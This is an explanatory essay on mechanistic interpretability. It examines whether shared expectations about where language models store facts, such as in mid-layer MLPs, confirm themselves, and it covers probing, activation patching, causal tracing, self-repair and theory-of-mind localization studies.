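# Folk localization priors in interpretability, and whether they confirm themselves

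## What does it mean to say where a network computes something?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of the computations inside it. Much of this work tries to locate those computations. For example, when a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", researchers want to know which parts of the network were responsible, whether those parts are early or late, and whether they are one unit or thousands spread throughout. The field has come to share expectations about the answers, such as that facts are stored in the middle of the network. Because of these expectations, researchers look in some places first and sometimes look no further. To judge the expectations, a reader needs to know roughly how a language model works, what tools researchers use to study it, and what different things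 people mean by "where".

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that take in text and output a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). For simplicity, we treat each of the eight words in the Eiffel Tower prompt as one token.

The model starts by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. From then on it keeps one running vector at every token position, which researchers call the residual stream. In small models this vector has hundreds of dimensions and in large ones it can have tens of thousands, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer has an attention part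 and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h$ is the running vector, $a$ the output of the attention part and $f$ the output of the MLP part. Every step is an addition. A layer can cancel something only by adding its negative, so whatever an early layer contributes stays in the stream until a later one cancels it. This already complicates talk of location: information that a researcher finds at layer 40 may have arrived there at layer 3.

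The MLP part transforms each token's vector separately, so its output at "Tower" does not depend directly on the vector at "of". Attention heads, the units that make up the attention part, move information between positions. A head assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues show, by rewriting the equations, that where a head draws from and what it copies are separable. All of this information passes through the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes as the only channel between components in different layers and positions.

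Heads draw only on the current and earlier positions, so the vector at "Tower" can reflect the words "The Eiffel Tower" but not the later information that the sentence is about a city. The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last position, "of". After the final layer, it multiplies that vector by a matrix that yields one score, or logit, per token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Somewhere in the stack, then, heads have to bring something about the tower to "of", and somewhere the network has to get from the tower and the word "city" to "Paris". A complete claim about location therefore names a token position as well as a component.

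### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, the numbers the network produces while it runs. To probe for cities, researchers might run several hundred prompts that mention landmarks, save the activation vector after layer 10 at the last token of each landmark's name, and train the classifier to predict the city from that vector. If the probe succeeds on landmarks it was not trained on, the activations at that layer and token contain information about the city, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different directions in the activations, so researchers can't tell from accuracy alone which direction to investigate further.

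Activation patching tests whether the model uses what a component computes. The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and again on "The Colosseum is in the city of", copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, then lets the first run continue. If the output shifts from "Paris" toward "Rome", the answer depends on what that component passes on, and the size of the shift measures how much. The patch has to be selective to be informative. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), notes that replacing a layer's entire output just produces the answer to the other prompt, because everything passes through that point. Causal tracing, the variant behind the best-known claims about facts, blurs the subject of the prompt with noise and restores clean activations piece by piece. Ablation, a cruder related method,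 replaces a component's output with zeros, an average, or its output on an unrelated text.

In steering, researchers add a vector to a model's activations at a given place while it runs, to test whether this shifts its behavior in a chosen way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts the most famous case. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When the team held the direction at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the direction can drive behavior. It is weaker evidence about what the direction does in normal use, because the model never reaches ten times the maximum on its own.

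Weight editing permanently changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, whereas probing, patching and steering leave the model unchanged once the run is over. If a researcher edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should answer "Rome" to reworded questions too, and still place the Louvre in Paris. Retraining all the weights might teach the model the new location but also change its answer about the Louvre. Researchers want to learn from an edit whether changing a small set of weights is enough to replace the fact without wider damage.

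### Three meanings of "located here"

Someone who says that a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower is located in layer 15 may be making any of three claims. Representational localization means that the information can be read out from a restricted set of units, and the evidence comes from probes. Causal localization means that intervening on a restricted set of units changes the behavior; patching, ablation and steering bear on this. Editable localization means that changing a restricted set of weights changes the knowledge without wider damage, and only an edit can test it. Each claim also requires a comparison with other parts of the network. For example, a probe's success at layer 15 does not single out that layer if probing works just as well at layers 5 to 30.

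The three can come apart, and arithmetic gives an unusually clean case. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number written in another base. The input consists of a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at zero. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1 the right answer is 15. A formula gives the solution:

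$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The formula divides N by B^D, drops the fraction, and takes the remainder after dividing by B. The networks answered 99.83 percent of unseen cases correctly, and probes suggested that they might follow this formula. At the position of the digit D, after an early layer, a probe recovered the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A regression on the three raw inputs reached only 0.50.

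The output positions get information from the D position through attention. Darade and Thorat then patched this route, replacing what it carried with what it would have carried on another problem. If the route carried the quotient to the output, patching from a problem with a different N should have changed the answer. It never did, and neither did patching from a problem with a different B. When the other problem differed only in D, the networks switched to that problem's answer 99.84 percent of the time. So a probe can read the quotient at the D position, but the output takes only D from there. The three inputs reach the output by mostly separate routes and combine late. The probe result looks weaker still because some of the intermediate quantities were almost as readable in untrained networks.

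These are tiny networks with one task, so we can't use them to estimate how common such a split is in large language models. They do show that it can happen even when the probe result looks excellent and fits a sensible theory. Similarly, in the Eiffel Tower example, a probe might find "Paris" at the position of "Tower" while the heads carry over only which landmark it is, and the model works out the city later, at "of".

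Editing can also identify a different location from the other two. An edit to a late layer might change the output from "Paris" to "Rome" while leaving intact the earlier computation that produced "Paris".

### The choice of unit

Where a network computes something also depends on what counts as a place. A network has few layers, so researchers can test every one, but a layer holds so much that knowing a fact is "in" it explains little. Attention heads are more specific, and testing all of them is inconvenient but feasible. Most heads do several unrelated jobs, though, and Mueller and colleagues note that one usually cannot tell a head's function from its output alone. Neurons, the single numbers in an activation vector, are smaller still, but one neuron may also respond to unrelated things, such as capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

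Many researchers have therefore turned to learned features. A feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. The Golden Gate Bridge direction is one example. To find features, researchers usually train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. These features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, but they depend on the autoencoder, and a second one may produce different features.

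The same finding can be compact in one of these descriptions and spread out in another. If a concept's direction draws equally on all 4,000 dimensions of a layer's vector, someone counting directions finds it in one place and someone counting neurons finds it in 4,000, and both are right. The individual dimensions of the residual stream have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that interact with it, and get a model that behaves identically. "Not concentrated in a few neurons" therefore does not mean "not localized", and a claim that something is or isn't localized is incomplete without the units being counted.

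Researchers often start from the unit that their method handles. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a tendency to assume that a phenomenon is organized at whatever level the method gave promising results, and they argue for treating the unit as a hypothesis. Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier. In the prefrontal cortex, they can still decode which task an animal is doing from the activity of a whole population of cells after excluding every cell that is individually selective for the task. Studying only the selective cells would therefore miss other cells that carry information about it. It can also be a mistake to assume that information is always distributed, since some single units in artificial networks have a clear meaning and a matching effect on behavior. Sometimes the algorithm is more stable than the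 components. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm behind a task stayed much the same across training and model size while different heads came to carry it out.

### Redundancy and self-repair

The most natural test of whether a component matters is to remove it. Unfortunately, other components may make up for the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model prompts that call for a fact. They knocked out one attention layer at a time and measured how much every later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer. In one example, when they removed the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70 percent of the lost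 score. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of the network at random. An earlier guess was that dropout might teach networks to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair in single attention heads on ordinary text. Suppose a head's own output adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found it in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and very erratic. On some tokens, the model did better without the head. Part of the self-repair, perhaps 30 percent, came from a rescaling step at the end of the network, which amplifies everything else when one contribution is removed. They thought a single explanation unlikely.

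Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, suspected that the components that seem to compensate for a deleted one do nothing new when it disappears. Instead of deleting a signal, they turned it down in steps, on a task where four models (from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) classify statements as true or false. The response of a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay flat for a while and then rise. But 68 of 81 downstream units responded roughly in proportion to the signal. Of those, 52 were counterweights, which oppose the signal and ease off as it weakens, and 16 reinforced it. One neuron in Gemma went from −2.1, against the model's answer, to +3.9, in its favor, as the team weakened the signal and then reversed it. On this account, the counterweights are active all the time, and the apparent rescue is their opposition easing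 off when the signal is deleted.

It is unclear how far this extends. The evidence comes from one kind of judgment and a well-studied circuit in the small model GPT-2, where seven of the ten heads the test could reach fit the pattern. Rescaling, which Rushing and Nanda found important, explained at most 4.5 percent of the effect here. Under either account, claims about location have to allow that a component may do something in the intact network even if removing it changes nothing. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the more important a component is, the better the network tends to withstand its loss.

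A large effect can also mislead. When researchers briefly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. Hu and colleagues use this case to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. The sudden silencing disrupted downstream circuits, so the breakdown was weak evidence of what the region itself contributes.

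### Folk localization priors

A folk localization prior is an expectation about where in a network a computation or piece of knowledge sits, one that researchers across the field share and often rely on without testing it again. The phrase is a descriptive label and not an established technical term. "Prior" comes from statistics, where it means what one believes before seeing the data. Four such expectations are especially common:

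- MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the world.
- Early layers handle grammar, and later layers handle meaning.
- The middle layers are the best place to work with abstract concepts, whether to read them out or to steer by them.
- In-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change to the weights, happens in induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

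Researchers have good reason to want shortcuts like these. Take a model with 50 layers and a residual stream of 4,000 dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which makes 16,000 per layer and 800,000 in all. Patching each neuron separately takes 800,000 runs for one token position in one prompt. Neurons also work together, and there are about 320 billion pairs. The number of possible sets doubles with each added neuron, and there are infinitely many possible directions, so nobody can search them exhaustively.

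Even a layer sweep, which repeats one measurement at every layer, takes a lot of time and compute when each measurement involves training something or grading long answers. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a comparison of interpretability methods on models with planted behaviors, reports results for layers 7, 14 and 15 of a 16-layer model, and mentions earlier work that had concentrated on the middle layer. Success rates differed substantially between these layers. Researchers have to choose the layer before the experiment starts, and a roughly correct expectation can save months of work.

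## How could an expectation about location confirm itself?

An expectation about location confirms itself when it leads researchers to gather evidence that would seem to support it even if it were wrong. For example, expecting facts to be in the middle layers can save researchers months of work, but it can also make mistakes harder to notice. They will run their experiments in those layers and count any success as support for the expectation. Success supports it only if the experiments would have been less likely to succeed had the facts been elsewhere.

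### Three conditions

Three conditions can bring this about:

- Narrow search: researchers look only or mainly where they expect a result.
- A permissive test: the test also passes at wrong locations.
- Missing failures: failed tests go unreported, or researchers explain them away.

Testing only the expected location and using a permissive test each do limited damage alone. Suppose researchers wrongly expect to find a fact in layer 15 and test only that layer. If the test is strict, it fails, and they learn that they were wrong. If they run a permissive test at every layer, it passes nearly everywhere, which should make them suspicious of the test. But if they run a permissive test only at layer 15, it will probably pass, and they will have no reason to look further. The test may still fail occasionally, but the expectation survives if nobody hears about the failures or takes them seriously.

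Some tests used in interpretability have been too easy to pass. Researchers often interpret a direction in activation space by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from many of the main laboratories, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that this often yields a plausible explanation even for an arbitrary direction. They also cite work showing that some gradient-based methods for scoring which parts of an input mattered gave scores that depended on neither the model nor how the data was generated.

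Failures can also go unreported without anyone hiding them. Researchers who study a circuit (a group of components that together carry out a task) usually guess what a component does and test the guess several times over. Sharkey and colleagues note that papers rarely describe these rounds and instead present only the final description, so readers can't tell how many guesses came before it.

A correct expectation can produce the same record as a self-confirming one. If a fact is in layer 15, researchers who look only there will succeed every time, without the work of testing other layers. We therefore can't tell from their successes alone whether the expectation was correct or self-confirming. We also need to know what results the same experiments would have produced if the fact had been elsewhere.

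Some expectations make themselves true. Customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In a neural network, this could happen only through training. Developers can train a network to represent chosen concepts in chosen components, so a developer who expects a concept in a certain layer could put it there. After training, the weights stay the same whatever anyone believes about them, so an expectation can confirm itself only by affecting the evidence that people collect.

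### A worked example

Take some invented numbers. A test for whether a fact sits at a given layer passes 90 percent of the time at the right layer and 70 percent of the time at a wrong one. Researchers believe that it passes at a wrong layer only 10 percent of the time. They start with even odds that the fact is in layer 15, run the test there on three independent sets of prompts, and get three passes. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates:

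$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right layer})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong layer})}\right)^3$$

The researchers assume rates of 0.9 and 0.1, so they calculate the odds after three passes as 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. With the true rates of 0.9 and 0.7, the odds are about 2.1 to 1, so they should be 68 percent sure rather than 99.9 percent. Reaching 729 to 1 with this test would take 27 passes in a row. If the three sets of prompts resemble each other, even 2 to 1 is too high.

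More experiments at layer 15 are a poor way to discover the mistake, because even if the fact is elsewhere, the test will pass three times in a row about a third of the time. The researchers are wrong about how often the test passes at wrong layers, and they can measure this directly by running it at other layers, such as random ones.

With a test like this, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. The test fails 10 percent of the time at the right layer and 30 percent at a wrong one, so a single failure shifts the odds against layer 15 by a factor of 3, and it takes more than four passes to offset that. A literature that reports every pass but omits the failures has therefore lost most of its information. If only passes are published and nobody counts the attempts, readers may see the same record whether the layer is right or wrong.

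A second problem remains even with a better test at layer 15. The claim that the fact is only in layer 15 and the claim that it is in every layer from 5 to 30 give the same probability of a pass at layer 15. The likelihood ratio is 1, so no number of passes there changes the odds between the two claims. A test at layer 25 could help distinguish them, because only the wider claim places the fact there. A single pass at layer 25 would favor the wider claim 9 to 1 if the test were as strict as the researchers imagined, but only 9 to 7 with the permissive test.

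### Shopkeepers, gamblers and brain scans

Economists have a precise account of how people can keep believing something false when everything they see agrees with it. Game theory usually defines an equilibrium as a state in which each player does the best they can given what the others would do, and is right about what the others would do in every situation. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 1993 paper "Self-Confirming Equilibrium" weakened this by requiring players to be right only about what they observe in actual play. Suppose a shopkeeper believes that a price cut would start a price war with the shop across the street. She never cuts her prices, so she never finds out that the other owner wouldn't have reacted. Her belief fits everything she has seen. This can happen without a permissive test or a missing failure, because the false belief is about something she never tries. Researchers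 who believe that layer 25 contains nothing useful, and so never test it, are in the same position.

Even careful reasoners may not explore enough to correct a mistaken expectation, as Michael Rothschild showed in 1974. He studied how a shop should set prices when it doesn't know the demand, and treated this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payoffs and learns about a machine only by playing it. Suppose the gambler knows that machine A wins half the time. Machine B wins either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and she thinks both equally likely. She tries B three times and loses each time, which would happen 6.4 percent of the time if B were the better machine. She now thinks there is a 23 percent chance that B is better, and expects it to win about 45 percent of the time. Depending on how much she cares about later winnings, it may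 be rational to switch to A. Playing A teaches her nothing about B, so she never has a reason to go back.

A gambler can reason correctly and still play the worse of two slot machines for the rest of her life, because a few early losses on the better one led her to stop trying it. A research field could likewise abandon a useful layer after poor results in a few early experiments. It makes sense for each researcher to work where others have succeeded. The field would benefit if someone went back to check the layer, but that person would bear most of the burden.

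Brain imaging researchers worry about a third mistake, circular analysis, also called double dipping. A 2009 paper by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues made it widely known in neuroscience. If researchers pick, from the many thousands of points in a brain scan, those that respond most strongly to faces, and then use the same data to show that these points respond to faces, they will succeed even if the data are noise. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives a less obvious case. A group of neurons shows no overall change after some manipulation. The researchers then split the neurons by how active they were beforehand, and the quiet ones seem to have become more active. But some of them had been quiet only by chance, and would have become more active without the manipulation.

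The same can happen in a layer sweep. Suppose researchers run a test with a 5 percent false positive rate at 32 layers of a model that contains nothing of interest. The chance that at least one layer passes is 81 percent (treating the layers as independent, which they aren't quite). If the researchers then report that layer without correcting for the number of layers they tested, the location is an artifact. This mistake isn't always easy to notice. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" statistics until they lose track of which came first.

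The standard way to avoid circular analysis is to choose the location using one part of the data and test it on another. Another way is to fix the location in advance from earlier studies, as a folk localization prior does. So the habit that narrows the search also protects against circular analysis. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes this dilemma for recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity. Researchers who choose a time window by precedent can miss a real difference outside it, while fitting the window to the data can produce a false one. A layer sweep with separate data for the final test avoids both problems but takes more work.

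Researchers can also reason in a circle by reusing knowledge instead of data. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analysis of noise from circular analysis of knowledge, in which a speculative hypothesis gets credit for something that existing knowledge already explains. This tends to happen when researchers compare the new hypothesis with a strawman. Suppose someone proposes that layer 15 stores facts and shows that destroying its output ruins the model's answers. The result is evidence against the hypothesis that layer 15 does nothing, but few people believed that hypothesis. A useful test would compare the result with what we would expect from damaging any layer.

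### Streetlights and theories

Sharkey and colleagues use the term "streetlight interpretability" for the habit, in research on circuits, of deliberately picking tasks that are simple to define and study. The term comes from an old joke about a drunk man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them somewhere else. Successes on these simple tasks give a misleading impression of how hard it would be to explain an arbitrary task. Attempts at less convenient circuits have gone less well.

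This complaint is about the choice of tasks, and could extend to the concentration of research on a few models, but it only partly applies to the choice of locations. Researchers who look in the middle layers usually believe they are looking in the right place, whereas the man in the joke doesn't believe his keys are under the light. That belief makes a mistake harder to notice, because someone who searches a place for convenience at least knows that they haven't searched elsewhere.

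A broader argument is that no method could be free of expectations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explanations are theory-laden, meaning that they depend on the concepts and prior beliefs of the people who produce them. For example, researchers don't specify which features a sparse autoencoder should find, but by using one they have already assumed that the model represents features as directions and that only a few are active at a time. With some popular variants, they have also assumed that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers are most likely to make bad assumptions when they believe they have made none.

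Assumptions about location can enter through the choice of method. Sharkey and colleagues mention evidence that some representations span several layers. An autoencoder trained on layer 15 alone cannot show this, and someone who relies on it will describe whatever it finds as a feature of layer 15. Hu and colleagues point out that activation patching results can also depend on choices that look purely technical, such as how researchers corrupt the prompt and score the output.

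Even if all evidence depends on theory, it doesn't follow that every expectation confirms itself. A thermometer depends on a theory of how liquids expand, but it can still show that you don't have a fever. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. Whether an expectation confirms itself depends on whether a particular experiment, with all its assumptions, could have come out against it.

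### A hard case: theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. To find the brain regions behind it, neuroscientists have people read some stories in which a character has a false belief and others in which a photograph or map is out of date. Both kinds involve a wrong picture of the world, but only in the false-belief stories is that picture in someone's mind. The regions that respond more to the false-belief stories are the candidates for theory of mind.

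AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, tried this on ten language models with ten stories of each kind. In each model they found the 1 percent of units with the strongest contrast, removed them, and measured the model's accuracy on questions about where an object is and where a character thinks it is. This lowered accuracy more than removing random units did in four models, but not in the other six. A similar contrast, between sentences and strings of made-up words, had found language units that mattered in every model they tested. AlKhamissi and colleagues reported the theory-of-mind results as inconsistent and listed their use of a single benchmark among the study's limitations. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), a short university announcement of the work, presents the units as found and omits the six negative results.

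Some of the same researchers tested this more thoroughly in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). They kept the ten-against-ten stories but used 11 language models and three theory-of-mind benchmarks, and they compared removing the selected units with removing random units and the least active ones. Removing the selected units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the benchmarks. They also selected units by contrasting hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. Removing these units hurt theory of mind more than removing the theory-of-mind units did on all three benchmarks.

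The models may have no special units for theory of mind, or the method may fail to find them. Jamaa and colleagues leaned toward blaming the method, and suggested using more varied stories and examining units deeper inside each layer. They could have been explaining away a failure, but they could also have been right, and the way to find out was to try again with a better method.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used 1,400 stories and 20 models to test whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). The stories covered false beliefs, economic games, moral intent, irony and deceit, and the paper spelled out six predictions. Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on the scale of the paper's statistical model. Removing the same number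 of the least responsive units also lowered performance, by only 0.06 less, so without this control the effect would have looked about four times as large. The difference was statistically credible. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for such models, a model that gets 60 percent right would lose about 6 percentage points in total, of which about 1.5 come from removing the theory-of-mind units rather than the least responsive ones.

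One of the six predictions failed. The data didn't clearly show that removing the units hurt pragmatic reasoning more than basic language skills. Even the units from the stories about irony and deceit, which would be expected to matter most for pragmatic reasoning, didn't have the predicted effect, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. In some of the models they also tested entity tracking, which means keeping track of which object is where, and it suffered about as much as theory of mind. So the units may do something more general than reasoning about minds, especially since many false-belief stories are about moved objects.

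*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used a different method. The researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as whether someone who has just won (or lost) a competition feels joyful or sad. For each neuron, they estimated how much the answer would change if the neuron's activation came from the other problem. They did this for 46 tasks in six large models, picked the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task, and disrupted them while the model worked on other tasks. Disrupting neurons picked for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 percent on average, and on language, physical and formal reasoning tasks by 2.0 percent. The effect was specific, though smaller than in the other three domains. For formal reasoning, such as arithmetic and code, the drops were 32.0 percent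 within the domain and 3.0 percent outside it.

Han and colleagues may have gotten a better result because they chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, while the earlier studies chose units by how differently they responded to two kinds of story. A unit can respond strongly to false beliefs without affecting the answer. But Han and colleagues also used larger models, other tasks and a different kind of unit, so we can't be sure which of these changes explains the improvement. Their result also depends on counting neurons. The neurons for social, physical and formal reasoning were concentrated in the same mid-to-late layers, so a search for the layer that handles theory of mind would have found no separate place for it.

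It was reasonable to build a better test after the first study, because that study was small and finding little was only weak evidence that there was nothing to find. Suppose it had a 30 percent chance of detecting real units and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A negative result would then have a probability of 70 percent if the units exist and 95 percent if they don't, which would lower even odds that they exist only to about 0.74 to 1. Running tests until one passed and reporting only that one would have been biased. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, five attempts give a 23 percent chance of at least one success when there is nothing there.

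On the whole, this search was good practice. All four studies looked through every layer and compared the chosen units with others, which showed that much of the damage in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment had nothing to do with choosing the right units. The researchers also published their failures. The weak point is how later papers covered them. Neither of the two 2026 papers discusses Jamaa and colleagues' result in its main text, though both mention the earlier study with mixed results. Someone who starts from these papers will read about one inconclusive attempt and a success, and may never learn of the test in which the arithmetic units did more harm.

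## Are facts stored in the middle of the network?

On average, this is roughly true. In most of the language models that researchers have examined, MLPs in the early and middle layers contribute heavily to recalling a fact, specifically at the last token of the subject's name, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower". But the layers that matter most vary with the fact and the wording of the prompt, and a model can often reach the same answer through other layers, so this doesn't mean that each fact has its own place there. In some models, attention in the earliest layers also contributes heavily.

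### MLPs as memories

The expectation grew out of an observation about equations. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that the MLP part of a layer has almost the same form as a key-value memory, a kind of lookup table in earlier neural networks. An MLP compares its input vector $x$ with a list of vectors called keys. It then adds up another list of vectors, called values, in proportion to how well each key matched. Leaving out constant terms,

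$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of neuron $i$, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A key-value memory also rescales the matches so that they sum to 1, which an MLP does not do.

Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favors the tokens that usually come next. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recounts an example in which one key responded to periods of time that end in the letter "a". A fact could be stored in the same format, with a key that responds to "Eiffel Tower" and a value that raises the score of "Paris". This reading is still common, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as one interpretation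 of what MLPs do. But the equation describes every MLP, including one with random weights, so it shows only that an MLP could hold facts.

It also leaves open what counts as one memory, as Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) explain in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, which presents a tool for exploring where models store facts. If each neuron is a separate memory, a fact may be stored in a few neurons. Other researchers treat the pattern of activity across all of a layer's neurons as the key used to look up a fact. In that case, the layer's output weights store all its facts together, and no neuron is dedicated to a single fact.

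### Knowledge neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues took the view that neurons are separate memories. In their 2022 paper "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers", they argued that a fact comes down to two to five neurons. They worked with BERT, a model that fills in blanks. To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its usual value $\bar{w}$ and added up the resulting changes in $P$, the probability of the right answer:

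$$\alpha = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\gamma = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

Only one neuron varies, so the integral equals the probability with the neuron at its usual value minus the probability with it switched off.

The method then keeps the neurons that score highly on many rewordings of the fact. In Niu and colleagues' version, a neuron must reach at least 20 percent of the top score on at least 70 percent of the prompts. They then raise or lower the 70 percent threshold until between two and five neurons remain. The small number therefore comes partly from the search, which is designed to return a handful of neurons even for a fact that depends on thousands.

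Niu and colleagues ran this search on grammar, using the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". They found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, and the plural neuron turned up for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. The grammar neurons were about as concentrated as the neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that goes with both singular and plural nouns but appears more often with plural ones. Interventions on such neurons overturned at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which the knowledge neuron method produced the intended new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

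They conclude that MLPs hold patterns of word use and not knowledge. Whether to accept this depends partly on what counts as knowledge. For the question of location, it matters more that the search found equally compact sets of neurons for grammar. This makes finding a few neurons for a fact weak evidence that facts are unusually concentrated. Changing those neurons had only a small effect, which suggests that much of what determines the answer lies elsewhere. The neurons were also in the topmost layers of BERT, so this line of work did not point to the middle of the network.

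### Causal tracing, step by step

The claim about the middle layers comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They introduced causal tracing and applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The method runs the model on one prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
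2. In the noised run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the model starts processing them. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one token position and layer they put back the activation from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

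If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information about the subject that the model can use to answer. The indirect effect of an activation is the size of this recovery:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}$$

This number is hard to compare between prompts, because some answers start out much more probable than others. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore divided it by the whole gap that the noise had opened:

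$$\text{restored fraction} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noised}}}$$

A fraction of 0 means restoring the activation made no difference, and 1 means it brought back the original probability. In an example from their paper, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run. If restoring some activation raised it to 0.6, the restored fraction would be (0.6 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.65.

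Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, a gap of 18.5 points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of that gap. They had expected a strong effect in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, but the strong effect at the end of the subject's name was new.

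The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added, so this result doesn't show which layer supplied the information. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

In a further test, they restored the residual stream at an early layer while freezing the outputs of later MLPs at that token to their noised values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, so the earlier effect must have passed through the later MLPs. Freezing attention in the same way did not cause this drop.

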